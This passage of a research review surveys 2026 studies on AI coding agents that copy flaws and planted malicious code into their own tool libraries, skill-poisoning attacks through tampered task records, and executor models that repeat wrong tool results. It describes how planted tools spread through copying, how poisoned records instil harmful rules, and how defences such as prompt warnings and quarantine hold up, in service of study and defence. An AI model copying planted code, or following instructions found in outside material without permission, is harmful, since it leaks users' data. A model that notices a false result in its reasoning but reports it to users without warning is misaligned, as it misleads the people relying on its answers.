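The gap is probably larger partly because the agent had to read the surrounding C and C++ code to do the job, whereas it could ignore the neighbouring web applications. Task selection also matters. The researchers started with 1,507 recorded flaws and kept only those with a fix inside a single function and similar code elsewhere in the project. They then reviewed about 50 of the remaining 253 by hand to arrive at 20. A typical programming task may have no such similar code to copy, so the 35.4 points measure the effect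 when such code exists. The tasks also had no neutral version, so the figure combines the harm from bad examples with the help from good ones.

The agents seem to have copied specific patterns rather than become careless in general. When the neighbouring applications had weaknesses that couldn't occur in the new one, the effect was small and inconsistent. When those applications had only one type of weakness, the new flaws were mostly of that type.

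### What prompts changed

Sun and colleagues repeated the tasks with a few extra sentences in the prompt. Telling agents to follow the project's structure and style, an ordinary request in software teams, increased the harm from insecure neighbours. In the backend tasks, the harm to GLM 5.3 doubled from 4.5 to 9 points. In the C and C++ tasks, the gap widened for every agent, to between 39 and 55 points.

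In the backend tasks, warning agents not to bring in bugs from existing code removed the harm for Claude Opus 5, reduced it for GLM 5.3 and made no difference for GPT-5.6 Sol. The warning also made secure neighbours less beneficial than they were under the instruction to follow the project's style. The agents apparently relied less on all existing code, whether or not it was secure.

A general reminder to follow good security practice raised success rates overall, but agents still did worse beside insecure code. With this reminder, GPT-5.6 Sol solved every C and C++ task beside secure code and 68% beside insecure code. With either the warning or the reminder, the gap between the two settings was 11 to 32 percentage points for each of the five agents.

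This makes the quality of a library's first tools important. If an agent writes a currency converter that doesn't check its input, later agents may model a tax calculator and a payroll tool on it. Sun and colleagues warn of a cycle in which each copied flaw becomes a template for more, but they tested only one step of it.

A rough calculation suggests that the share of secure tools could level off in such a cycle. Suppose that each new batch of tools is written using the previous batch as examples, and that the share of secure tools rises linearly with the share of secure examples. Based on GPT-5.6 Sol's results in the C and C++ tasks, if a share s of one batch is secure, the secure share of the next is 0.42 + 0.49s. The share stops changing when s = 0.42 / 0.51, or about 82%. A fully secure library would decline to that level over a few batches, and a fully insecure one would improve to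 it. A real library could do worse if agents keep retrieving the same flawed tool, or better if people repair the flaws they find.

### Recognising a flaw after writing it

The agents in the ETH Zurich study often had the knowledge to avoid the flaws they wrote. Sun and colleagues took the vulnerable C and C++ answers from GLM 5.3, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra and asked each agent, in the same conversation, to review its code for bugs. The agents identified the specific flaw in 69.9% of cases on average, not counting vague warnings or unrelated bugs. GPT-6 Astra had the highest rate, at 75.8%, and Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest, at 64.2%.

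Without such a question, they rarely mentioned the problem. Claude Opus 5.5 raised it in 11.8% of its final messages about vulnerable code and Claude Opus 5 in 5.9%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM 5.3 and GPT-6 Astra never did. In a separate copy of each conversation, the researchers asked the three reviewing agents why they had written the code that way. In 76.5% of cases, they answered that they had followed another part of the project, which had a similar flaw. A model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence by itself, but here it agrees with the controlled comparison.

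An agent that finds a flaw when asked about bugs may not have noticed it while writing the code, so we can't conclude that the agents knowingly wrote unsafe code. People also miss mistakes in their own drafts that they would spot at once when proofreading. A separate review step is worth adding, since it takes only one more question and the agent already has the code.

Such a review would still miss about three in ten of these flaws. It is also unclear how many false alarms it would raise, because the researchers asked only about code they already knew was vulnerable. If an agent wrongly reported bugs in most of the secure answers, a library that relied on it would reject many good tools, or send them back for changes that could introduce new faults.

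### Why an author's tests miss its own mistakes

A model that writes tests for its own code can get either the input or the expected answer wrong, although testing seems to offer firmer evidence than the model's opinion of that code. The model may never test the converter on an invoice in yen. Or it may try 5,000 yen, work out the expected answer by following its own code, and record 50 yen as correct, so the converter passes a test it should fail.

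*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) measured this effect in five smaller models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The models solved tasks from three standard programming benchmarks, and the researchers kept the programs that ran without crashing but gave some wrong results. To focus on faults that are hard to find, they dropped programs that failed more than half of the reference tests. The models then wrote tests for the remaining faulty programs. A test counted as catching a fault only if the faulty program failed it and a correct program passed.

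Tests caught about 14% of the faults when the model wrote them in the same conversation as the code, as coding agents often do, and 25% when it wrote them in a fresh conversation from the task description alone. Tests written from both the description and the faulty code were hardly better than tests written from the code alone, so the model seems to have made little use of the description when it could also see the code. Asking it to reason step by step, or to check its tests afterwards, didn't close the gap.

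Line coverage, the usual measure of thoroughness, would not have revealed the problem. It is the share of a program's lines that the tests run, and it averaged over 95% for every model in both arrangements. One reason coverage can miss such faults, given in *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (2026), is that ordinary inputs may run the same lines as inputs at the edge of what a function accepts. The yen invoice, for example, goes through the same division by 100 as the euro invoice. But catching faults takes more than unusual inputs. Konstantinou and colleagues found that tests written from the description often triggered fewer of the faults than other tests, yet caught more of them. They suspect that these tests had better expected answers.

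A low catch rate partly results from selecting difficult faults, but other evidence also suggests that better inputs aren't enough. In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026), researchers gave models inputs known to trigger the faults, along with an explicit description of the correct behaviour. The resulting tests still caught at most about 30% of the faults in model-written code.

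Model-written tests can do much better in other circumstances. *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026) reports that they caught 69% of 29 real bugs in Python projects, compared with 17.2% for the existing human-written tests. But the human-written tests were general-purpose, whereas the models were given relevant retrieved context. The study also covers tests written when a developer is fixing a known bug, and a model that has just finished a new tool has no known bug to test for.

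The easiest improvement is to write the tests before the code, or in a separate conversation that contains only the task description. Taking the expected answers from solved examples, as Cai and colleagues did, also keeps the model from inventing them, but a small set of examples could easily lack a yen invoice.

### Unchecked and checked skills

The same weakness appears in skills, where much of the content is advice rather than code. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with and without skills on 87 automatically checked tasks in fields such as finance, engineering and cybersecurity. Skills curated by people raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5% across 18 combinations of model and agent software.

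For three of those combinations, the researchers also had the agent write its own skills. One session read the task and wrote a skill without solving the task, and a fresh session then attempted the task with only that skill. All three combinations did worse with these skills than with none.

| Agent | No skill | Skill written by the agent | Curated skill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
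| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

The drop of 1.3 points that Jiang and colleagues cite comes from an earlier version of this benchmark. The newer figures are worse, but they don't show that the skills' content was bad. Li and colleagues examined twelve individual runs with Codex and Gemini, and in ten of them the agent never opened its generated skills. In Claude Code, where both sessions shared one run, writing the skill sometimes used up the effort needed for the task. One of the few successes was weak evidence of reuse, because the skill listed the answers to that particular task.

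When agents did use their skills, they sometimes repeated the skills' mistakes. For a task about finding the mass of a scanned object, the model that wrote the skill guessed that the measurements were in millimetres, stated this as fact and built a thousandfold conversion into the script. Both agents that received the skill ran the script without questioning it and submitted a mass that was wrong by a factor of 1,000. The curated skill warned against this assumption. However, the benchmark's maintainers later changed the checker to accept the millimetre reading too, which makes the case less clear-cut.

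Later work suggests that self-written skills can help if something checks them first. In *SkillRevise* (2026), a model wrote a skill, an agent tried it on the task, and the automatic checker reported what had failed. The model then diagnosed which failures were the skill's fault and edited the skill, drawing on a short list of common repairs. The system allowed up to three rounds of revision and kept the version that performed best.

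On an earlier set of 86 SkillsBench tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 31 (36%) without a skill, 34 (40%) with a skill written in one attempt, and 53 (62%) with a revised skill. Most of the gain came in the first round of revision, which raised the total to 47. Four other models also improved on these tasks. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) notes that only 79 of the 86 tasks are in the current set and that some of those have changed, so these results aren't directly comparable with current SkillsBench figures.

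The 62% is probably higher than a library would score on new work. The system revised each skill on the same task it used for scoring and stopped as soon as one version passed, so the agent had up to four chances at each task. Retrying alone doesn't seem to explain the gain, because GPT-5.5 solved only 33 tasks when the researchers gave it the same feedback and let it rewrite the skill freely for three rounds. But that comparison also left out the rule of keeping the best version, which may account for some of the difference. With the rest of the system in place, free rewriting solved 52 tasks, almost as many as the structured method.

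Skills that GPT-5.5 had revised also helped four other models, which suggests that the skills contained more than tricks suited to one executor. Each of those models did even better with skills revised for its own use. The final test in Bai and colleagues' robot study was stricter, because it used layouts that had played no part in the repairs.

*SkillRevise* depends on a checker that can already distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and the paper warns that sparse or poorly matched tests can lead to skills that satisfy the tests and little else. A checker that tests only whether the task succeeded would also approve the archive tool in Shao's example, which unpacks ordinary archives correctly. Benchmarks come with a checker, but a company that wants a currency converter has to supply its own. It could use invoices that its accountants have already converted, as long as some are in yen.

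## Experiments on malicious code that agents copy into their own libraries

Agents that copy honest mistakes from neighbouring code may also copy malicious code. In the earlier example, an outsider's exchange-rate tool also sends invoices to a stranger. If the company's bookkeeping agent runs this tool from the library, the tool's name appears in the agent's records. Once somebody discovers the leak, the company can stop it by searching for that name and deleting the tool.

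The agent might instead use the outsider's tool as a template for a payroll tool and copy the hidden code along with the useful code. The agent never runs the outsider's tool, so a search for its name finds nothing. Deleting the outsider's tool leaves the payroll tool in place, and later tools modelled on the payroll tool can carry the same hidden code.

*EVOMAL* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when agents copy planted tools into their own libraries, whereas earlier research mostly examined the effects of running such tools.

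### How often agents copied planted code

The researchers added eight malicious tools to a library of 232 ordinary ones and surrounded the harmful code with material designed to make agents copy it. An agent then worked on 153 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of 500 real software problems, and had to write a reusable tool for each. For every task, the software retrieved the five tools with the closest descriptions, as Voyager did. The agent could read these tools' code but not run it, so they could cause harm only if the agent copied from them. A sandbox supplied fake passwords and kept the harmful code from contacting any outside network.

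Six models each served as the agent. They added a new malicious tool to the library in 20.3% to 41.8% of tasks, or 31 to 64 new tools per model. Nearly all of these tools also ran and contacted the simulated attacker's server. The rate at which models added malicious tools depended little on what the harmful code was meant to do, and it did not consistently rise or fall with model size.

For a new infection to occur, the software must retrieve a planted tool and the agent must then copy from it. At least one of the five retrieved tools was planted in 78.4% of tasks, regardless of the model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro copied from a planted tool in 53.3% of those tasks, compared with only 25.9% for GPT-OSS-120B. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's overall infection rate was therefore 41.8% (0.784 × 0.533).

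An attacker could succeed with a single planted tool. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rate was still 19.6% with one planted tool among the 232 ordinary ones. The rate rose to 60.1% with eight planted tools and only 64 ordinary ones, because the planted tools had less competition for the five places.

The researchers also ran a control in which the same eight tools contained neither the wrapping nor the harmful code. The measured rate was still 0.7% to 13.7%, so the measure counts some harmless code that resembles the planted pattern. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rate was 11.1% when the planted tools contained the harmful code without special wrapping, but 13.7% in the control. The 11.1% is therefore weak evidence by itself for one of Wu and colleagues' main conclusions, that the vulnerability is inherent in agents that write tools from what they read. The ETH Zurich experiments by Sun and colleagues support the general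 point better, because their agents copied flaws that had no wrapping.

Planted tools did even better when their descriptions were tailored to one kind of task. The highest rate was 86.7%, or 13 of 15 tasks, for Qwen3-Coder-Next on a group of testing tasks. The control rate for that group was 46.7%, so the attack accounts for about six of the 13.

### When copies outlive the original

To test whether an infection would last, the researchers let the library change over several rounds. In each round, the agent worked through all 153 tasks, and then the software replaced a random half of the library, not counting the planted tools, with tools the agent had just written. The researchers removed all eight planted tools after the first round, so any further copying had to start from tools the agent had written.

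Three of the six models stayed infected. Five rounds after the removal, Qwen3-Coder-Next was adding a malicious tool in 68% of tasks, about twice its starting rate. Gemma 4's rate had risen by about five percentage points to 29.4%, and Devstral's had barely changed. GPT-OSS-120B's rate had fallen to half its starting level, and the infections in DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M2.7 had almost disappeared.

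Wu and colleagues explain these differences with a branching process, a model that epidemiologists use for infections. Its central quantity is the reproduction number R, the average number of new malicious tools that each existing one gives rise to in a round:

R = copying rate × retrievals per round × share of new tools kept

The infection can grow if R is above 1 and dies out if R is below 1. Suppose an agent copies a malicious tool 30% of the times it reads it, the software retrieves each malicious tool for eight tasks per round, and the library keeps half of the new tools. Then R = 0.3 × 8 × 0.5 = 1.2, and 20 malicious tools grow to about 50 in five rounds. If the software retrieves each tool for only four tasks per round and the agent still copies 30% of the time, R drops to 0.6, and the 20 tools shrink to one or two over the same five rounds.

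DeepSeek-V4-Pro copied most in the main test but did not sustain the infection, partly because its tools were closely tied to the tasks it wrote them for. After the researchers removed the planted tools, the software did not retrieve any of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's malicious copies in 765 chances (153 tasks in each of five rounds). Qwen3-Coder-Next wrote more general tools, which kept matching unrelated tasks. It also copied its own malicious tools in 63% of cases, compared with 44% for the original planted ones.

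But the formula did not predict DeepSeek-V4-Pro's result in advance. The researchers had estimated retrievals by adding each malicious copy on its own to the original library and counting the tasks that would retrieve it. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the average was about 12 tasks, which put R far above 1. The table compares the formula's values with the average factor by which each model's infection rate changed per round once the planted tools were gone.

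| Model | Main test | Control | R from the formula | Observed change per round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 36.6% | 4.6% | 7.33 | × 1.15 |
| Gemma 4 | 23.5% | 2.0% | 4.44 | × 1.04 |
| Devstral | 37.3% | 11.8% | 6.55 | × 0.98 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.3% | 0.7% | 1.30 | × 0.87 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 20.3% | 2.0% | 1.78 | × 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 41.8% | 13.7% | 5.51 | × 0.46 |

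All six values of R are above 1, but only two infections grew, and the formula's predictions were too high by a factor of 1.5 to 12. Some overshoot was inevitable because the library held only about 240 tools, and an R of 7.33 would multiply the malicious tools about 20,000-fold in five rounds. But limited space doesn't explain why two infections shrank by half in each round. The researchers suspect that other tools by the same model crowded the malicious copies out of the five retrieval places, though they haven't tested this directly. The formula shows which factors matter, but it can't yet predict whether an infection would spread in a company's own library.

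### What screening submissions can't do

Wu and colleagues also prove a limit on defences that check only what outsiders submit and which tools the agent runs by name. Once the agent has read a planted tool, such a defence can't change the chance that the agent copies it. What the agent writes depends on the model, its instructions, the task and the retrieved tools, so a defence that alters none of these and never inspects the new tool has no effect on what the agent writes.

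Screening can still help by keeping planted tools out. If screening cut the share of tasks in which DeepSeek-V4-Pro reads a planted tool from 78.4% to 10%, and the copying rate stayed at 53.3%, the model would add a malicious tool in about 5% of tasks instead of 41.8%. But screening has to happen before the agent reads the tool, because blocking or deleting the tool afterwards doesn't remove any copies the agent has made.

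The theorem doesn't cover scanners that read the agent's own new tools, so these have to be tested by experiment. A list of the planted tools' names caught none of 275 malicious copies, as expected. Bandit, a widely used scanner for Python code, caught 85% of them but also flagged 19% of the agent's clean tools. It relied on one recognisable feature of the harmful code, and a small change to that feature cut the catch rate to 7%. Two AI classifiers caught 2% and 11%.

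A company that discovers a planted tool therefore needs another way to find the copies. *SkillJack* (2026), a study of harmful skills learned from tampered records of past work, suggests attaching a list of sources to every derived skill, so that removing a source triggers a review of every skill derived from it. For copied tools, the list would have to include what the agent read while writing the tool, not just what it ran. In the *EVOMAL* experiment, such a list would have flagged about 120 of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 153 tasks, and 64 of those produced a malicious tool, so reviewers would have had to read many clean tools to find the malicious ones.

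### A warning and a quarantine

The simpler of the two defences that Wu and colleagues propose is a short warning in the agent's system prompt. It describes the kind of wrapping to distrust and tells the agent to copy only what the task needs. With the warning, each model added a malicious tool in at most 1.8% of tasks, both in the main test and on a second, harder set. The highest rate in any of their tests was 6.7%, or one task out of 15.

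The warning also made agents copy harmless code less often. In the control, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's copying rate fell from 13.7% to 2.0%, which is a drawback in a library meant for reuse. The share of tasks completed did not fall significantly for any model, but a task counted as completed if the agent submitted a solution within its limit of 15 steps, whether or not the solution worked.

The warning's wording matters a great deal. Two versions that urged caution without telling the agent what to refuse left the rate at 30.1% and 31.4%. The people who wrote the effective version had also designed the wrapping, so they knew what to warn about. They rewrote the wrapping in several ways to get around the warning, and the rate stayed at or below 1.3%, but they didn't test an attacker who knows the exact text and optimises against it. Sun and colleagues warned agents about accidental bugs, such as a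 missing security check, which gives an agent nothing suspicious to recognise. Their warning helped only some models.

Other researchers have tried two similar warnings, described in *EvoSkill Injection* (2026). The first tells the agent to treat retrieved skills as untrusted and inspect them before use. The second tells it to ignore any skill that conflicts with the user's intentions. This is aimed at skills that are harmless in themselves but wrong for the situation, like the tool in Shao and colleagues' study that left patients' ages in medical records.

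The second defence in *EVOMAL* is a signed quarantine, which works whether or not the model acts on a warning. It splits the library into two parts. Agents can retrieve tools only from the first part, which holds tools that a trusted curator has approved with a digital signature the agent can't forge. Everything the agent writes goes into the second part, the *quarantine*, where no agent can retrieve it. Retrievals of malicious copies fall to zero, so R also falls to zero, whatever the copying rate.

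Wu and colleagues proved this result but did not test a working system. The proof assumes that the curator never signs a malicious copy and that quarantined code can't reach the agent some other way, such as through error messages or summaries of past sessions. It also assumes that no tool leaves quarantine, which would keep the library from growing as intended.

In practice, a curator would review new tools and release the good ones, so the guarantee would be only as strong as the review. However, an imperfect review could still stop the spread. If it misses a share m of the malicious copies, R is multiplied by m. To bring R below 1, the review would have to catch slightly more than one copy in six if R starts at 1.2, and more than four in five if R starts at 5.

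Quarantine doesn't prevent the first infection. If a planted tool has passed the curator, agents can still read it, copy it and run their copies, as often as they would if it were the only malicious tool in the library. A simpler defence, a filter that checked each new tool before it was saved, kept every malicious copy out of the library. But the agent ran each new tool before saving it, so the harmful code had already contacted the attacker's server in 49 of 153 tasks. Preventing this would require checking each tool before its first run, or keeping it in a sandbox from that run onward.

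### Harmful rules learned from successful work

Some systems build skills from records of earlier tasks instead of copying code. One model carries out the tasks, and another reads the records and writes down what seemed to work. In these systems, an attacker can influence a skill without submitting one.

In *When Experience Becomes Instruction*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) combined 3 records from an attacker with 27 clean ones in each batch. In the malicious records, the attacker credited an unsafe action with a task's success or blamed its absence for a failure. The action appeared in the resulting skill in 546 of 600 trials on one system and 369 of 600 on another, Trace2Skill. The researchers examined the skills' text without running them, and they had switched off the first system's optional quality checks. They also tried requiring each lesson to have support from several independent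 sources. According to the survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), this rule blocked all 25 harmful lessons in a preliminary test, but each lesson had support from only one group of records, so an attacker with several convincing identities might still get through.

*SKILLPOISON* (Zhang, He and colleagues, October 2026) showed that an attack can work with records that contain nothing unsafe or false. The attacker chooses up to 15 records of tasks that the agent solved correctly and attaches notes explaining why a certain step led to success. The step is right for those tasks but wrong for others, and the system learns it as a general rule without the conditions under which it holds.

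In the bookkeeping example, the records might cover only invoices in euros, dollars and pounds, with notes saying the totals are correct because each amount was divided by 100. The resulting skill would tell the agent to divide every amount by 100, which is the same error as the yen bug but caused deliberately. There is no malicious file for a scanner to find, and each record passes a check because its total is correct.

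One of the tests asked whether two sentences mean the same thing. The harmful rule was to compare the words they contain, which fails for "flights from Oslo to Rome" and "flights from Rome to Oslo". An attack counted as successful when the agent answered correctly without it, answered wrongly with it, and showed signs of following the rule. On Trace2Skill, the success rate was 95.71%, and accuracy fell from 78.6% to 3.8%. On a second system, AutoSkill, the success rate was 17.86%, the lowest of the six main results. Trace2Skill gives the agent the learned skill in every task, whereas AutoSkill retrieves it only when it seems relevant, which probably explains part of the gap.

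An accuracy of 3.8% on yes-or-no questions is far below chance, so the rule must have given the wrong answer to nearly all of the test questions. Ordinary work would contain fewer such questions. The data-analysis tests are closer to what a tool library does, and in those the attack succeeded in 30.56% and 36.64% of cases. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the program ran normally and produced a wrong result, so every success was a silent error.

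Both the choice of records and the notes seem to matter in this attack. With AutoSkill, on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy was 24% under the full attack and returned to 96% without the notes. The attacker in this study needs considerable access. Someone who can only upload a tool to a public library could not carry out the attack, but an insider or someone who had broken into the record-keeping system might.

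Testing the finished skill is a better defence than inspecting the records if the tests go beyond the conditions in which the skill was learned. A few yen invoices would expose the bookkeeping rule. Tests are less likely to expose a harmful instruction about how the agent should behave. *Appreciation Teaches Unauthorized Execution* (2026) describes skills, also learned from experience, that direct an agent to carry out instructions found in outside material without the user's permission. An agent with such a skill could pass every test that contains no outside instructions.

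### How realistic the attacks are

Several choices in the *EVOMAL* experiment made copying more likely than it would be in ordinary use. The researchers used keywords to select tasks that called for the kind of tool they had planted. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's copying rate was 41.8% on those tasks and 25.8% across all 500. They also asked for a new tool on every task. If an agent wrote a tool for only one task in ten, and nothing else changed, the 25.8% rate would fall to about 2.6%. An agent that could run the retrieved tools would often do that instead of writing its own, which would mean fewer copies but more direct harm from the planted tools. The researchers also replaced half of the library after every 153 tasks, which few companies would do.

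Success rates also vary greatly between research teams. Before testing their own attack, Zhang and colleagues tried two earlier ones, including Chen's, on Trace2Skill and AutoSkill. Only 3 of 36 attempts put the complete harmful behaviour into a skill. Chen's attack failed in all 18 of its attempts, although Chen and colleagues had reported a 61.5% success rate on Trace2Skill. When Zhang's team adapted the same attack to the sentence-comparison test, it succeeded in 93.55% of cases on Trace2Skill. Researchers who propose a new attack have little incentive to tune older ones, and these rates depend so much on the set-up that they are a poor guide to how often an attack would work elsewhere.

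Wu and colleagues also found similar copying rates outside simulated agents, when DeepSeek-V4-Pro ran inside two agent products that people use, Claude Code and OpenHands, though still with the researchers' own library. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports attacks on Hermes, an open-source agent framework that updates its own skills and memory. Planted material persisted across sessions, and the framework's built-in security scanner blocked only 1 of 40 attacks. Attackers are also trying related ideas in public. VirusTotal (2026), a malware-scanning service, found a published skill with text urging agents to spread it. None of this work measured how far copied code spreads in a library that a company relies on.

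The six models in the main *EVOMAL* test all have open weights, and stronger models may behave differently. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra copied accidental flaws much as older models did. But code that sends passwords to a stranger is easier to notice than a missing check, so a strong model could be more likely to spot the planted code and leave it out.

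## Experiments on whether the executing model notices wrong results

An accidental or deliberate fault in the library does less harm if the executor notices that a result looks wrong. A plain program can catch only the kinds of error that somebody has written a check for. A language model might do better because it has some knowledge of what things cost, for example, and could flag a hotel bill of 50 yen as suspiciously low.

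Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) first stated the problem clearly in *Tools Fail*. They argued that most failures of the tools themselves are silent, so the model has to detect them without an error message. They gave five models arithmetic problems together with a calculator's output, then made the calculator return wrong answers. For (2 + 3) × 5, it might return 21, 205 or −25. The models often copied the wrong number and made up reasoning to support it, and they generally did worse than with no calculator.

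When GPT-3.5 reasoned step by step, it got 46% of the problems right with the broken calculator. Adding two sentences that warned the model the tool could be wrong and asked it to verify the output raised this to 81%. GPT-4 improved from 86% to 89%. But when the models only had to accept or reject a result, warnings made the smaller ones reject many correct results. The models were also better at spotting errors that changed many characters of the answer than errors that were numerically large.

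### Error messages and plausible values

Each model in that experiment had only one sum to think about, but an executor usually meets a wrong result in the middle of a longer job. Kraishan (2026) tested that situation in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, using 1,920 trials. Six models from the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families worked through 24 simulated multi-step tasks, such as booking travel or managing files. In most trials, one tool call went wrong once, and the agent received either an error message or a plausible but wrong value, such as a number that was off by 20% to 60% or a list with an item missing. Another model, which had not been told whether there was a fault, then read the agent's next message and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

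Agents reported a problem in 91.3% of the trials with an error message, 58.8% of those with a wrong value, and 26.8% of those in which the call had worked properly. They noticed error messages about a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed parameter almost equally often, although each calls for a different response.

The 58.8% probably overstates how often the agents noticed the fault, because they would have made some of those reports anyway. If they complain about 26.8% of results whatever the tool returns, the fault itself prompted a report in only (58.8 − 26.8) / (100 − 26.8), or about 44%, of the remaining trials. The 58.8% is also uncertain because there were so few tasks (the 95% interval runs from 46% to 71%). It could also be too low, because an agent that noticed the error but wrote nothing about it counted as having missed it.

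Kraishan also told two Claude models to check briefly, after every call, whether the result was what they expected. Their detection rate for wrong values went from 60.6% to 59.6%. This may differ from the finding in *Tools Fail* because these agents had to carry out a plan as well as judge a result.

### What a report from the executor is worth

Suppose a company's executors make 100,000 runs and one result in 500 is wrong, giving 200 wrong results and 99,800 correct ones. At Kraishan's detection rates, the executors would sort them as follows.

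| | Executor reports a problem | Executor reports nothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong results | 118 | 82 |
| Correct results | about 26,700 | about 73,100 |

Only about one in 228 of the results the executor reported (0.44%) would be wrong, compared with 0.2% of all results. A bookkeeper who spent two minutes on each report would need about 900 hours to find the 118 reported errors, and would miss the other 82.

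This calculation assumes that laboratory rates apply to ordinary work, which nobody has shown. An executor that processes similar invoices all day might raise far fewer false alarms. But even if it flagged only 1% of correct results, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms alongside the 118 true reports.

The reports are more useful when counted together, because a stored tool repeats its mistakes. Suppose all 200 wrong results are yen invoices. The executors would report a problem with about 118 of them, compared with about 54 at the usual rate of false alarms. If somebody counted the reports by currency, the company could see that something was wrong with yen invoices without trusting any single report. Counting wouldn't expose a backdoor that alters one invoice a year.

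### Right answers that models give up

An executor may repeat a tool's wrong answer because it can't tell that the answer is wrong. To separate this from misplaced trust, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, had 14 models do the same tasks with and without a tool. The tools were web search, a sub-agent that summarised documents and a code executor that did arithmetic. For each tool, the researchers' software replaced the relevant part of a genuine result with something false but plausible.

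| Tool | Model repeated the false result | Model repeated it although it could answer correctly alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 35.5% | 33.5% |

The code executor is the closest of the three to a stored tool. In the runs behind these figures, its numbers were off by between 1% and 100%, and half of them also had the wrong sign. When the errors ranged from about twofold to a hundredfold, the models still repeated 24.5% of the false results. The yen bug, a hundredfold error, is at the upper end of that range.

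Models differed greatly in how often they repeated false results. GPT-5.4-nano could solve 93.6% of the arithmetic problems by itself, yet it repeated the false result it was given on 60.2% of those. Muse Glimmer-30B, which was about as good at arithmetic, did so on 4.7% of the problems it could solve. A company choosing an executor would learn little about this difference from ordinary benchmark scores.

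Models also sometimes repeat a false result after noticing that something is wrong. Two Qwen models made their full reasoning available. In 88% to 96% of the arithmetic runs where they repeated a false result, their reasoning mentioned that something didn't fit, and in 64% to 73% it included the correct value. Across all models, only 4.2% of the final answers that repeated a false search or arithmetic result included a warning to the user. When an executor's reasoning is available, checking it may therefore reveal more than checking the final answers.

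Six models repeated false arithmetic in 40.2% of cases when it came from a tool they had called, but in 1.8% when the user supplied the same false arithmetic. The set-ups also differed in other ways, such as whether the model had tools available, so the source of the number may not fully explain the difference.

### Results with something missing

A tool can mislead the executor by leaving out data, even if everything it returns is correct. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) ran four agents on 30 tasks with real files and databases. Of the 2,100 runs in which they set up a fault in one of the tools, 17.3% ended with a wrong or unsupported answer stated as fact. The rate rose to 38.3% when the fault degraded the data, typically by cutting off some of the rows. In one case, the agent received only half of the rows and gave their sum, $32,000, as a company's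 total revenue, when the correct total was $48,750.

When the computer denied access to a file, by contrast, the agents usually said they couldn't answer. Kaynar and colleagues call the wrong answers fabrications, but an agent that adds up an incomplete list has failed to check that the list is complete rather than invented something. Agents that received partial or garbled data seldom repeated the call to see if the result changed.

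The researchers then had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, monitor the agents. Separate code checked whether the figures in each answer appeared in the tools' output or followed from it. Together, these measures cut the rate of wrong answers from 17.3% to 10.8%, but with degraded data they cut it only from 38.3% to 32.1%. The monitor stepped in only after an error message, and incomplete data doesn't trigger one. The code check would also pass an answer like the $32,000, which is the correct sum of the rows the agent received. It would also miss the yen bug, because the converter did output 50 yen.

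Telling agents to report unavailable data and never to make up a value made little difference with degraded data, where the rate went from 38% to 40%. An agent that has not detected missing rows has no reason to apply the instruction.

### Do stronger executors notice more?

*When the Tool Decides* (Wang and Vemuri, 2026) found that stronger models deferred more to a tool, so a company may not catch more wrong results by having a better model run its most important tools. The tool was a small neural network that sorts scientific papers into 40 subjects using the citations between them. Among Qwen2.5 models large enough to use it, the 1.5-billion-parameter model gave the same answer as the tool 60% of the time, and the 7-billion-parameter model did so 98% of the time. The larger model could also have asked for a score showing when the tool was likely to be wrong, but in 83% of cases it made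 only one call and took the answer.

Deferring to the tool was mostly sensible here. Without it, the larger model was right on 16% to 42% of papers, depending on how closely the citations followed subject lines, while the tool was right on 30% to 71%. Two models from other families, Mistral and OLMo, followed the tool in only 53% and 60% of cases and were less accurate than the tool alone. All of these models are tiny by current standards, so the study is weak evidence about the executors that companies use now.

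In Yang's more recent results, larger models did better, though not consistently. In arithmetic, Qwen3-235B repeated 37.9% of the false results and Qwen3-30B repeated 52.2%, but GPT-OSS-120B did slightly worse than GPT-OSS-20B. A smaller test of web search included GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6. Each repeated the false result about half the time, including on 33% to 40% of the questions it had answered correctly without searching.

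Evidence on whether extended reasoning helps models notice wrong results seems to conflict. In Kraishan's trials, models that reason at length before acting reported faults 9.3 percentage points less often than their ordinary counterparts, though the gap was clear only for Qwen. But reasoning halved the rate at which Qwen3-235B repeated false arithmetic in Yang's experiment, and Kaynar's agents gave more wrong answers (25.6% instead of 17.3%) when they had to act without reasoning. This may be partly because Kraishan counted what agents said about a result, whereas Yang and Kaynar looked at the final answer. A model that corrects an error without mentioning it scores well only on the second measure.

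### Cheap executors and stronger authors

None of these experiments tested whether a cheap executor notices a fault in code that a stronger author model wrote. The researchers mostly planted the faults themselves, and natural faults can differ from planted ones. Kraishan's planted fault occurred only once, so the agent could compare the odd result with normal ones before and after it. A latent bug gives the same wrong answer every time, so the agent has no normal results to compare it with. Natural errors may also be smaller than a planted error of 20% to 60%, or much larger, like the yen bug, so it is hard to tell whether the detection rates in these experiments are too high or too low.

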